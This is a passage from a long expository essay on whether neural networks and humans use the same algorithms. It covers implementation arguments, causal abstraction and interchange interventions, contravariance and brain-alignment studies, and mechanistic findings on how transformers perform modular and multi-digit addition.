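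Pylyshyn objected that the same reasoning would undermine every science. A flat earth is compatible with every observation so far if the laws of physics are strange enough, but scientists don't accept a theory that needs a new adjustment for each new observation. Pylyshyn (1979) did agree that it was easy to devise a propositional model with the same reaction times as mental rotation.

Pylyshyn's objection is strongest against a mimic whose speeds someone has adjusted to fit, because independent evidence about those speeds could show that it is a mimic. Anderson's result also weakens claims about algorithms less than it first appears to, because the function f pairs the states of the two theories and preserves the order of steps, which makes the theories strongly equivalent on Buller's definition. Behaviour leaves open only the format. A network could likewise store a carry in an unfamiliar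 format and still add by carrying.

Unlike Anderson, researchers who study neural networks can record every activation. They still have to decide which activations stand for which variables, and a philosophical puzzle shows how badly this can go wrong.

### Does a rock add?

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton. John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar. Shagrir observes in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* that a human and a rock would then have the same functional organisation.

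These arguments are against a simple account of implementation, which *Computation in Context* (2024) states precisely. On this account, a physical system implements a machine if some mapping pairs the system's physical states with the machine's states so that the physical changes match the machine's transitions. The adding machine from the first section, working on 1 + 1, goes through the states 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4 and halt. Over nine seconds, a rock warming in the sun also goes through nine physical states. We can map the rock's condition in the first second to state 1, its conditions in the next two seconds to state 2, those in the next four to state 3, the eighth to state 4 and the ninth to halt. Under this mapping, the rock has gone through the adding machine's states in the right order.

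Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answered that Putnam's mapping covers only what actually happened. An adding machine must also satisfy counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. If the tape had started with 2 + 1, the machine would have gone through a longer sequence and left a different result. The mapping doesn't assign any condition of the rock to 2 + 1, and nothing in the rock would make it respond correctly. Chalmers's *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* defines a system as implementing a computation when the system's causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

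*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defends a weaker claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run, which is the sequence of states in that run. Whatever this implies about minds, a trace is not enough to identify an algorithm. For example, the sequence 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, halt does not determine what the machine does with any other sum. Some philosophers doubt that Chalmers's account blocks every argument of Putnam's type, but any useful test of an algorithm has to include cases other than the run that occurred.

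### Swapping a value inside a network

Causal abstraction provides a way to test counterfactuals experimentally. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if, under some mapping between them, changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) uses a small task that Atticus Geiger and colleagues had studied earlier. The network receives four items and has to answer "true" if the left pair and the right pair both match or if neither does, and "false" otherwise. For A A B C, the left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false".

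One algorithm first works out whether the left pair matches and stores the result. Another simply stores a copy of the first item and does the rest later. To tell them apart, a researcher can run each algorithm on A A B C but replace the stored value with the one from a second input:

| Second input | Swap "does the left pair match?" | Swap the first item |
|---|---|---|
| D E F F | "No" replaces "yes", so neither pair matches: true | The items become D A B C: true |
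| D D F G | "Yes" replaces "yes", so nothing changes: false | The items become D A B C: true |

With D E F F, both algorithms change their answer to "true", although each input on its own gives "false". With D D F G, the algorithms give different answers, so this swap can distinguish them.

The researcher then does the same to the network. They run it on the second input, record the activations thought to hold the stored value, then run it on A A B C while overwriting those activations with the recorded ones. This is called an interchange intervention. The interchange-intervention accuracy is the proportion of these swaps where the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

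Two variables can share the same units. Suppose the sum of two activations represents the left comparison, and their difference represents the right one. Activations of 3 and 1 on the first input give a sum of 4 and a difference of 2, while activations of 1 and 1 on the second give a sum of 2 and a difference of 0. To replace only the first input's left comparison with the second's, the researcher must set the activations to 2 and 0, which keeps the difference at 2 and changes the sum to 2. Copying over only the first activation would change both comparisons.

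The alignment map is the function that translates activations into variables. The simplest kind assigns each variable its own units. A linear map can also use weighted sums of activations, as in this example. A non-linear map can itself be a neural network, as long as it is reversible. Geiger and colleagues train the map to make the swaps succeed. This is convenient, but the map may learn to perform computations that the researcher then credits to the network.

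### What happens if any map is allowed

Sutter and colleagues proved that, with no limit on the map, causal abstraction becomes trivial. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

- the possible inputs form a list, finite or endless, as strings of text do;
- different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no information about the input is lost;
- in every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output;
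- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
- the network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of values that real inputs produce. Since the activations identify the input, a complicated enough map can compute the algorithm's variables from them, even if the network never computed those variables. After a swap, the map's inverse can give activations that produce the required answer. A neural network that sorts and meets these assumptions would therefore match selection sort and merge sort equally well.

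Anderson's f and Putnam's mapping caused the same kind of problem. But here the map also correctly predicts the results of the swaps, so requiring counterfactuals to hold is not enough to prevent the problem.

The theorem covers only networks that solve the task, but Sutter and colleagues also tested untrained networks. They used Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. With a non-linear map, randomly initialised models of every size reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. These models had learned nothing, so the map must have supplied the ability to solve the task. On the equality task, the most complex map reached over 80% with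 an untrained network.

The map needed became simpler as training went on. The 410-million-parameter Pythia model began to solve the name task at around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map was almost perfect from the start, while maps with one or two layers became perfect only later. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly tracked the model's own. One would expect this pattern if the model gradually took over computation that the map had been doing.

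Limiting the map therefore makes success informative. A linear map can add and subtract activations but can't compare two items by itself, so if it finds a variable that records whether two items match, the network has probably done the comparison. But a linear map will miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. In the trained equality network, linear maps did much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in all three. The third layer may encode the variables non-linearly, or the non-linear map may have reconstructed them. Accuracy alone isn't enough to tell which, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose how complex the map should be. Even the linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task itself.

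It helps to repeat the search on an untrained network, since a method that succeeds there can't be measuring what training produced. It also helps to test the map on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map had low accuracy on the name task, apparently because it had memorised facts about particular names instead of finding a general variable.

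### Several explanations for one network

More than one explanation may also pass the same tests, a problem Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied in 2025. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) summarises their finding that one circuit (the part of a network that produces its behaviour on a given task) can fit several algorithms, and one algorithm can fit several circuits. So a researcher who has found an algorithm that fits has not shown that it is the only one.

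Sun and Toneva try to avoid the problem by testing whether two networks share an algorithm without identifying it. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task. They then compare activations and count how often a network is closer to its own variant than to the other network. If the two networks work in the same way, this should happen about half the time, which gives a score near 1. If a network is always closer to its own variant, the score is 0.

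Sun and Toneva first tried this on networks whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. Scores between different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and scores between sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01. The method thus detected partial similarity as well as identity, which is appropriate because the concept of "the same algorithm" has no sharp boundaries.

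On the name task, the average score was 0.13 between Pythia and GPT-2 models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families, although a few cross-family pairs scored unexpectedly high. The method measures how well a linear map can turn one network's activations into the other's, so it still depends on an assumption about encoding.

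In principle, someone could build a network that adds by carrying and compare it with a trained one in this way. Nobody can do the same with a person, because a person's activations can't be copied and overwritten. Evidence about the human procedure comes mostly from timing, errors and what people say, so it is usually weaker than the evidence about the network. Procedures that people carry out on paper, such as school addition, are an exception because the intermediate results are written down.

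### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

1. **The same answers.** Every correct procedure for the task gives these.
2. **The same growth in time or steps.** This rules out procedures that grow differently, if time is a fair guide to the number of steps.
3. **The same wrong answers.** A specific error, such as 35 for 52 − 27, fits fewer procedures than a correct answer does, though different procedures can share a weakness.
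4. **The same intermediate results**, in a spoken or written account or in a network's activations. The system may have this information without using it to reach the answer.
5. **The same effects when a researcher swaps an intermediate result**, using a simple alignment map. This is evidence that the network uses the result.
6. **Swaps that also work on new kinds of input, fail on untrained networks and fail for rival algorithms.** This is the strongest evidence available, but it applies only at the chosen level of detail and only against the rivals that someone has thought to test.

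## Do training and limited resources push networks toward human procedures?

Training and limited resources push networks toward human procedures to some extent, but mostly where people and networks face similar limits. Fewer solutions work for hard tasks than for easy ones, and networks trained on hard tasks develop representations that partly resemble each other's and the brain's. But transformers and people are short of different resources, so a method that is efficient for one can be useless to the other. Training can also fail to find a simple procedure that the network could have run.

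### The argument from shared limits

The argument from universality needs a further premise, such as that only one procedure could match human performance within realistic limits. Limits do rule out some procedures. For example, a limit of 20 comparisons for sorting eight numbers would allow merge sort but not selection sort, and a small memory would rule out a complete table of answers. With enough limits, perhaps only one procedure would remain, and any person or network that could do the task would have to use it.

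Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins proposed a version of this idea in 2024 and called it the contravariance principle. Among networks of a given size, harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions are likely to be more alike. They left terms such as "harder" informal. Yamins and Nayebi made these terms precise and proved a version of the principle in *Contravariance Theory* (2026).

They compare two networks layer by layer. The layers are weakly aligned if weighted sums of one network's values give the other's. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from a difference in scale. Suppose two units in network A have totals a₁ and a₂, and the corresponding units in network B have totals a₁ + a₂ and a₁ − a₂. These are weakly aligned, since adding and subtracting turns either pair into the other, but no unit in B matches a unit in A. Each unit then applies its fixed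 function, which in this example changes negative totals to 0:

| Totals in A | Totals in B | Activations in A | Activations in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| −1, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last two rows have different activations in A but the same ones in B. If A's next layer uses that difference, B's next layer can't match A's. So if two networks are weakly aligned at two consecutive layers, the units they use for the task must match individually.

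Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by the smallest number of such units a layer needs. If a layer has 100 units and the task needs 80 of them, at least 80 will match. They also prove that if two networks match at the last layer and have no redundant units, the earlier layers match too, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights.

Two networks that matched unit by unit at every layer would go through corresponding steps, so it would be fair to say they ran the same algorithm. But nobody has shown that large trained networks or brains lack redundant units. Yamins and Nayebi argue that language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the added units are useful. They must also assume that training does not favour the exceptional weights. Their proofs apply to artificial networks with the same kinds of layers, so extending them to a brain requires a further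 assumption about how neurons work.

#### Different data from the same world

Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea in 2024, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that networks trained on different kinds of data come to represent things similarly because all the data come from the same world. A network trained on photographs and one trained on text might both represent cats as more like dogs than like lorries. Yamins and Nayebi describe the evidence for the hypothesis as mostly empirical. They expect less similarity between such networks than between two networks trained on the same hard task.

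#### A preference for simplicity

Perhaps networks and people find the same solutions because both favour simple ones. Engineers often train networks with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. In small tasks such as modular addition, this can move a network from memorising its examples to using a general method.

Musat proved a connection between small weights and short programs. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Musat considered looped transformers whose weights are all multiples of some smallest size. For large K, the least total weight with which such a network can compute the function is about

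K / log₂ K

in units of that smallest size, ignoring signs. If the shortest program is a million bits long, this gives roughly 1,000,000 / 20 = 50,000 units.

This theorem is about the best possible weights, which training may not find. Kolmogorov complexity also ignores running time, which matters to people. Selection sort takes fewer lines to write than merge sort, but a person alphabetising 1,000 exam papers would finish sooner by sorting small piles and merging them.

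### Do networks converge with brains?

Researchers usually compare a network with a brain by showing both the same pictures, sounds or sentences, then looking for weighted sums of the network's activations that predict the recorded brain responses. Yamins and Nayebi review fifteen years of this work. In vision, hearing and language, networks that did better at their tasks generally predicted brain responses better. In vision, early layers tended to match early visual areas, and later layers matched later areas. Without being trained to do so, image networks also develop units that respond to stripes or edges at a particular angle, as many neurons do in V1, the first visual area of the cortex.

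Language research has produced similar results. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK*, the neuroscientist Ev Fedorenko and colleagues found that activity in different networks can be similar, both across networks and to activity in the brain. They call this "universality of representation", which is unrelated to the universality of Turing machines.

Training does not account for all of the resemblance between networks and brains. Yamins and Nayebi note that networks with random weights often predict brain responses well above chance, although trained networks usually do better.

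Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, tested how much a high score means by comparing 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second video clips. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, scored highest, but several other models did about equally well for most brain regions. The leading models included one trained to match pictures with captions and another trained to work out the three-dimensional shape of a scene. On one common measure, the best models predicted a person's brain responses at least as well as another person's brain did.

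The researchers then added a stricter test. Each region of the visual cortex resembles some other regions more than others, and this pattern is much the same from person to person. A model that works like V1 should therefore resemble the other regions to the same degrees that V1 does. No model matched the human pattern as closely as human brains match one another. The V-JEPA models did especially badly, and models with equal scores on the usual measure often had very different patterns.

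These results weaken the inference from a high score to a shared method, though they do not refute the contravariance theorems, since the models may have redundant units or their tasks may not be hard enough. Höfling and colleagues suggest that some of the similarity comes from regularities in natural scenes, which any good vision system would pick up whatever its task. They also cite a 2025 paper by Drew Linsley, Pinyuan Feng and Thomas Serre, which reports that better performance no longer brings a closer match to the brain. If so, recent models may have improved by moving away from the brain's solution.

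#### Why similar representations leave the algorithm open

Two systems with identical representations could still use different algorithms. For example, two chess programs can store the board identically but evaluate moves in a different order. The brain data in Höfling and colleagues' study had one value per location for each three-second clip, so they don't record the order of events within those three seconds.

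### How human and network limits differ

The argument from shared limits works best if people and networks have the same limits, which they do not. According to Quanta Magazine, a human brain has 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections, and runs on about 20 watts. An artificial network needs five to eight layers to match the complexity of a single biological neuron. But neurons rarely fire more than a few hundred times per second, while a computer chip goes through more than a billion cycles per second. Pylyshyn puts a basic mental operation at 20 to 100 milliseconds, which allows a person 10 to 50 operations a second. Most people can keep only about four to seven unrelated items in mind.

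The table compares a person with a 12-layer transformer:

| | Person | 12-layer transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in sequence | 10 to 50 a second, for as long as the person keeps going | 12 layers for each token |
| Steps in parallel | Many in perception, few in deliberate reasoning | All the tokens at once, in every layer |
| Short-term memory | About four to seven items | Direct access to every token in the context |
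| Outside memory | Paper, which is slow to write on and read | Its own written text, if it is allowed to write any |

To find the largest of 100 whole numbers, a person can read down the list and remember the largest number so far. This takes 99 comparisons, but only one number has to stay in memory.

A 12-layer transformer that answers in one pass can't make 99 comparisons in a row, but it can find the largest of 100 numbers with a single use of attention. Suppose the weights give each number a score of ten times its value. Attention raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives each number's share of the average. If the largest number is 58, its share is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times that of a 57. The average is therefore within 0.005 of 58, even if all the other 99 numbers are 57, and rounding gives the exact answer.

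This method never produces a "largest so far". It would be impractical for a person, who would have to calculate 100 exponentials and add them up. The person's method has too many sequential steps for the transformer. A transformer that can write a chain of thought could go down the list one number at a time, but the task wouldn't force it to. The example shows only which methods the limits favour, and a trained network might use neither.

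### What training finds and misses

Expressivity is what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and learnability is what training will find. Even if limited resources left only one good procedure, a network would acquire it only if training could find it.

Shaw and colleagues studied the gap between what transformers can compute and what they learn, using the parity task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. A person can start with "even" and switch between "even" and "odd" at each 1, which works for strings of any length. Transformers trained from random weights classified all the training strings correctly, but only 56.4% of strings whose lengths did not occur in training, where guessing gives about 50%. A transformer whose starting weights came from a compiler scored 100% on both. Suitable weights therefore existed, but training from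 random weights did not find them.

The researchers also tried to make training favour simple solutions by using an objective that counts the bits needed to describe the weights as well as the network's errors. This raised accuracy on new lengths only to 60.4%. Describing the trained weights took about 2.8 million bits, while describing the compiler's solution took about 870. The compiler's solution was far better by this objective, but training from random weights never came close to it. So a preference for simplicity in the objective does not guarantee a simple network.

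#### Learning a hidden rule

In a harder version of parity, only some of the digits count, and the learner has to work out which. Suppose the strings have three digits, and the examples are

- 100, odd
- 110, odd
- 011, odd

The first example shows that the first digit counts. In the second example, adding a 1 in the second position made no difference, so the second digit doesn't count. The third digit must then be the 1 that made the third example odd. Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, does this systematically. For strings of d digits, it needs a number of examples roughly proportional to d.

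Gradient training improves a network in small steps, but this problem provides almost no information about which steps help. A rule that is wrong about just one digit gives the right answer for exactly half of all strings, no better than a rule that is wrong about every digit.

Goel, Kakade and colleagues (2022), in *Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Succinct Learning Algorithms*, designed a network that provably overcomes this. It reuses one small set of weights within each layer and across layers. A few weights can therefore specify a whole program, such as Gaussian elimination, and random starting weights have some fixed chance of being the right ones. The method tries many random starts and keeps the one that does best on held-out examples. Given enough tries, it learns about as well as any efficient learning program of a fixed size.

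Goel and colleagues say that the constants in their proof are too large for the method to be practical. For example, if only one setting of 100 bits would work, finding it would take about 10^30 random starts on average. The theorem also guarantees only that the network will learn about as well as the best short program. The network could do so with a different program, so even this result does not imply that it would learn the textbook method.

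### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A task can also be too easy to force a network to learn the laws behind it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets. It had 12 layers and 109 million weights. The training data were 10 million simulated sequences, each from a solar system with up to ten planets, and came to 20 billion tokens. The network's predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect.)

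In Newton's theory, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers tested whether the network had learned anything equivalent. They reasoned that a system's assumptions show in how it generalises from a few examples, so they trained the network a little further on new tasks and looked at its predictions.

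One of these tests used 100 small sets of examples in which the correct output was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. A network that had organised its knowledge around those quantities should have made similar predictions for planets with similar values. The network tested often made similar predictions for very different situations, and different predictions for similar ones.

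They also trained the network to predict the strength of the force and used a program to search for a formula that fitted the network's predictions. The search gave a different formula for each of five random samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not involve distance. The same program found Newton's formula in all five samples when it fitted the predictions of a simple comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

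The researchers gave a smaller version of the force task to the 2025 language models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed a planet's positions with ten of the force values filled in, but didn't say that these values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and none of the resulting formulas was Newton's.

The experiment shows that a network can make near-perfect predictions without having learned Newton's law in a form it can apply to new tasks. It does not show what method the network used for the orbits. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it relied on a collection of narrow rules of thumb. They found something similar in networks that were trained on the board game Othello and almost always chose legal moves. When they trained one to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong, but its incorrect board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real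 one. The network had learned enough about the board to find legal moves, which the original task required.

#### How memory can change the method

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the problem to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so at the start of training neighbouring intervals were no more alike to the network than distant ones. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions the transformer could use.

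A method based on Newton's law can predict a planet's next position from just its last two. Suppose a planet moves in a circle of radius 1 around a sun at (0, 0), and the time step is 0.2 in units that make the pull of gravity 1 at that distance. Its last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199) after the next step. Gravity shifts this by 1 × 0.2² = 0.04 towards the sun, which gives (0.980, 0.199), correct to three decimal places.

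A method based on Johannes Kepler's work uses the shape of the whole orbit instead. Planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, so the network could fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it. Three exact positions determine the shape, and more positions help average out errors.

The researchers tested how well weighted sums of the network's activations could recover the quantities that each method needs:

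| Past positions available | R² for forces | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network represented forces almost perfectly when it had a short memory, but with a long memory it represented the ellipse almost perfectly and made more accurate predictions. The amount of memory seems to have changed the method, even though the task was the same. People and transformers differ greatly in memory, which is a direct reason to doubt that they will learn the same procedure from the same task.

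The researchers did not check whether changing the force values inside the network changed its predictions accordingly, so the network may not use those values. People discovered both methods, so neither counts as the human one.

### Is human-like thinking too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that training could not produce human-like thinking. They present a proof that learning such thinking from data is computationally intractable, meaning the resources needed would grow impossibly fast. They conclude that AI systems built in the near future will be "at best decoys" that distort our picture of human thought.

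Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, sets out the proof and disputes it. The proof imagines an engineer who can collect as many examples as they like of situations and what people did in them. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit, that satisfies

chance of acceptable behaviour ≥ (number of acceptable behaviours / number of possible behaviours) + ε

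If 5 of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and the program only has to beat that rate by a small margin ε. The claim that nobody can reach this standard for human-like behaviour is more striking because the standard is very low.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You get a source of labelled bit strings and a promise that either some short program predicts every label correctly or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. You have to determine which is true. The problem is NP-hard, so an efficient way to solve it would also solve many other problems for which nobody knows an efficient method.

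Suppose the engineer had an efficient method for learning human-like behaviour. You could apply it to the labelled strings and test the resulting program on new ones. The program would beat guessing if and only if a perfect short program existed. The method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so it probably can't exist.

Guerzhoy objects that the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance can follow almost any pattern, while human behaviour is highly structured. Chess players' moves follow the rules of chess, for example, and photographs have regularities that random dots do not. A method could learn from human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary strings. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every pattern that a short program can produce, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

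If the proof worked, it would also rule out tasks that computers have already learned. It doesn't depend on the data being about people, so it would also apply to classifying the photographs in ImageNet, which networks have learned to do, and even to judging whether a picture is brighter than a certain level.

This objection succeeds if the proof is read as a claim about human-like thinking. Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website on language and literature, reported a talk in which van Rooij presented the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". But real networks have built-in tendencies, and some of these suit the data. Networks designed for images look for the same features in every part of a picture. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human-like thinking can be learned, and notes that a better proof would have to define "human-like" mathematically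 and account for such tendencies.

Guerzhoy also considers whether one could save the proof by pointing out that people can carry out algorithms, including some whose outputs are very hard to predict. But people often need pen and paper for this, and learning may become much easier if the training data include what they wrote down. Such data would also lead a network to human procedures more directly than shared limits do, because the network could imitate the written steps. This would apply much less to procedures that people carry out in their heads.

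## Do language models add numbers the way people do?

Language models mostly don't add the way people do if they answer straight away. The models that researchers have examined most closely add short numbers by doing several partial calculations at once, and nobody has found a step that carries a 1 from one column to the next. With longer numbers, a model that reads one digit at a time comes closer to the school method, because its activations encode column sums and carries. A model can also write out the steps of the school method before it answers, and those steps then affect the result.

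### Columns and numerals

Addition is a good test case because the steps of the school method are known exactly. For 36 + 59, you add the units to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. The tens then make 3 + 5 + 1 = 9, so the answer is 95. The method relies on a memorised table of one-digit sums.

It also relies on Arabic numerals, which have a separate digit for each power of ten. Addition is easy with Roman numerals, even though they make multiplication laborious in Marr's example. Without the subtractive shorthand, 36 is XXXVI and 59 is LVIIII. Pooling the symbols gives L XXX VV IIIII. Swapping five Is for a V, and then two Vs for an X, gives LXXXXV, or 95. This method needs only a few rules for exchanging symbols and no table of sums.

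The form in which a language model receives a number depends on how it splits text into tokens. Llama 3 has a single token for every whole number from 0 to 999, so it receives 36 as one symbol, with no digits to line up in columns. It has to learn from its training text that this symbol stands for a number ending in 6. Other models, such as Qwen3, receive each digit as a separate token.

### Adding by rotation

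The clearest results come from small networks trained on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Researchers often use a prime such as 59 instead of 12, so the numbers run from 0 to 58 and 58 + 1 = 0. Each number is a separate token.

In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer does this task. It places the numbers around a circle, so that each number becomes an angle, and adds the angles. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circle as a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The network stores an angle as two coordinates, its cosine and sine, and can add two angles with the identities

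cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.866), and 3 becomes 90°, with coordinates (0, 1). The identities give

cos(x + y) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(x + y) = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

These are the coordinates of 30°, which stands for 1. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this point. The answer 1 gets a score of 1, its neighbours 12 and 2 get 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side, gets −1.

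With 59 numbers, neighbours on the circle are about 6° apart, so the right answer would score less than 0.01 higher than the numbers next to it. Networks therefore use several circles and arrange the numbers differently on each. One network used three circles, on which consecutive numbers were 17, 3 and 44 places apart. On the first circle, the number that is 7 too high scores 0.99, compared with 1 for the right answer. Its total across all three circles is 0.56, compared with 3 for the right answer.

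A person might work out when a three-hour meeting starting at 10 will end by counting "11, 12, 1", or by adding 3 to 10 and subtracting 12. The network gets the same answer by multiplying coordinates.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that a slightly different network uses another method. They called the method above the "clock" and the new one the "pizza". Both networks were one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 59, but the one that used the pizza method gave every token the same attention weight.

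The pizza method also starts with numbers on a circle, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. On the 12-hour clock, four pairs that add up to 1 have these midpoints:

| Pair | Midpoint | Direction from the centre | Distance from the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 | (0.93, 0.25) | 15° | 0.97 |
| 11 + 2 | (0.68, 0.18) | 15° | 0.71 |
| 10 + 3 | (0.25, 0.07) | 15° | 0.26 |
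| 9 + 4 | (−0.25, −0.07) | 195° | 0.26 |

Since 195° is directly opposite 15°, all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, and the network finds the line closest to the midpoint.

This method has a weakness that the clock method lacks. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself. So is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. If θ is the angle between consecutive numbers, the two methods give a possible answer c these scores:

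- clock: cos(θ(a + b − c))
- pizza: |cos(θ(a − b)/2)| × cos(θ(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite sides of the circle. In the network with constant attention, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, and the clock formula for about 75%. This network got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle left in place and 91.4% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

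The clock method must multiply activations, which attention can do, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which ordinary units can compute easily. When Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the networks switched abruptly between the two methods. Some ran several imperfect versions of the pizza method in parallel, and others used methods without circles. So even on one simple task, a small change in design can change the algorithm a network learns.

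#### One algorithm after all?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and pizza methods are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. The number must be 10, because no other number below 91 is on both lists.

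A unit in one of these networks likewise responds to a set of numbers spaced around the circle, and the right answer is the number that best fits all the units' sets. This matches the theorem only approximately, because 59 is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. The researchers found this pattern in both kinds of transformer and in networks without attention, with up to four layers. The number of different circles grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

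This account still allows clocks and pizzas to compute each clue differently. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the two designs also have equivalent representations, once one studies whole groups of units instead of single ones. The dispute is partly about the level of detail. Both networks combine clues from several circles, but they may differ in how they combine two points. The method does not resemble column addition at either level.

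### Rules of thumb or a helix?

Language models learn addition from ordinary text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in a single token. They first looked for the parts of the network that mattered by replacing activations with those from a different problem. The parts they kept preserved 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score of the correct answer. In the later layers of Llama3-8B, about 200 units per layer (1.5%) were enough.

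Most of these units followed simple rules. One, for example, responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of the numbers in that range. Others responded to even numbers, to particular remainders or to patterns of digits. Several rules together can produce an answer that no single rule gives. Suppose one unit raises the scores of numbers from 150 to 180, another raises those of numbers that end in 8, and a third raises those of numbers from 140 to 165. Only 158 fits all three rules. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", and could assign 91% of the important units to at least one type of rule.

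To check that the model used these rules, the researchers switched off all the units of one type. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. It didn't fall to zero, partly because other rules still favoured the right answer. In Pythia-6.9B, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training, the rules built up gradually, with no sign of an earlier, different method.

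Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, described a more orderly process in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number by its position on four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and by its position along a line. A circle that also moves along a line traces out a helix. They proposed that the models add by the clock method on each circle. For 36 + 59 this would give:

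| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum, less any full turns | What the sum indicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | Odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | A multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | Last two digits are 95 |

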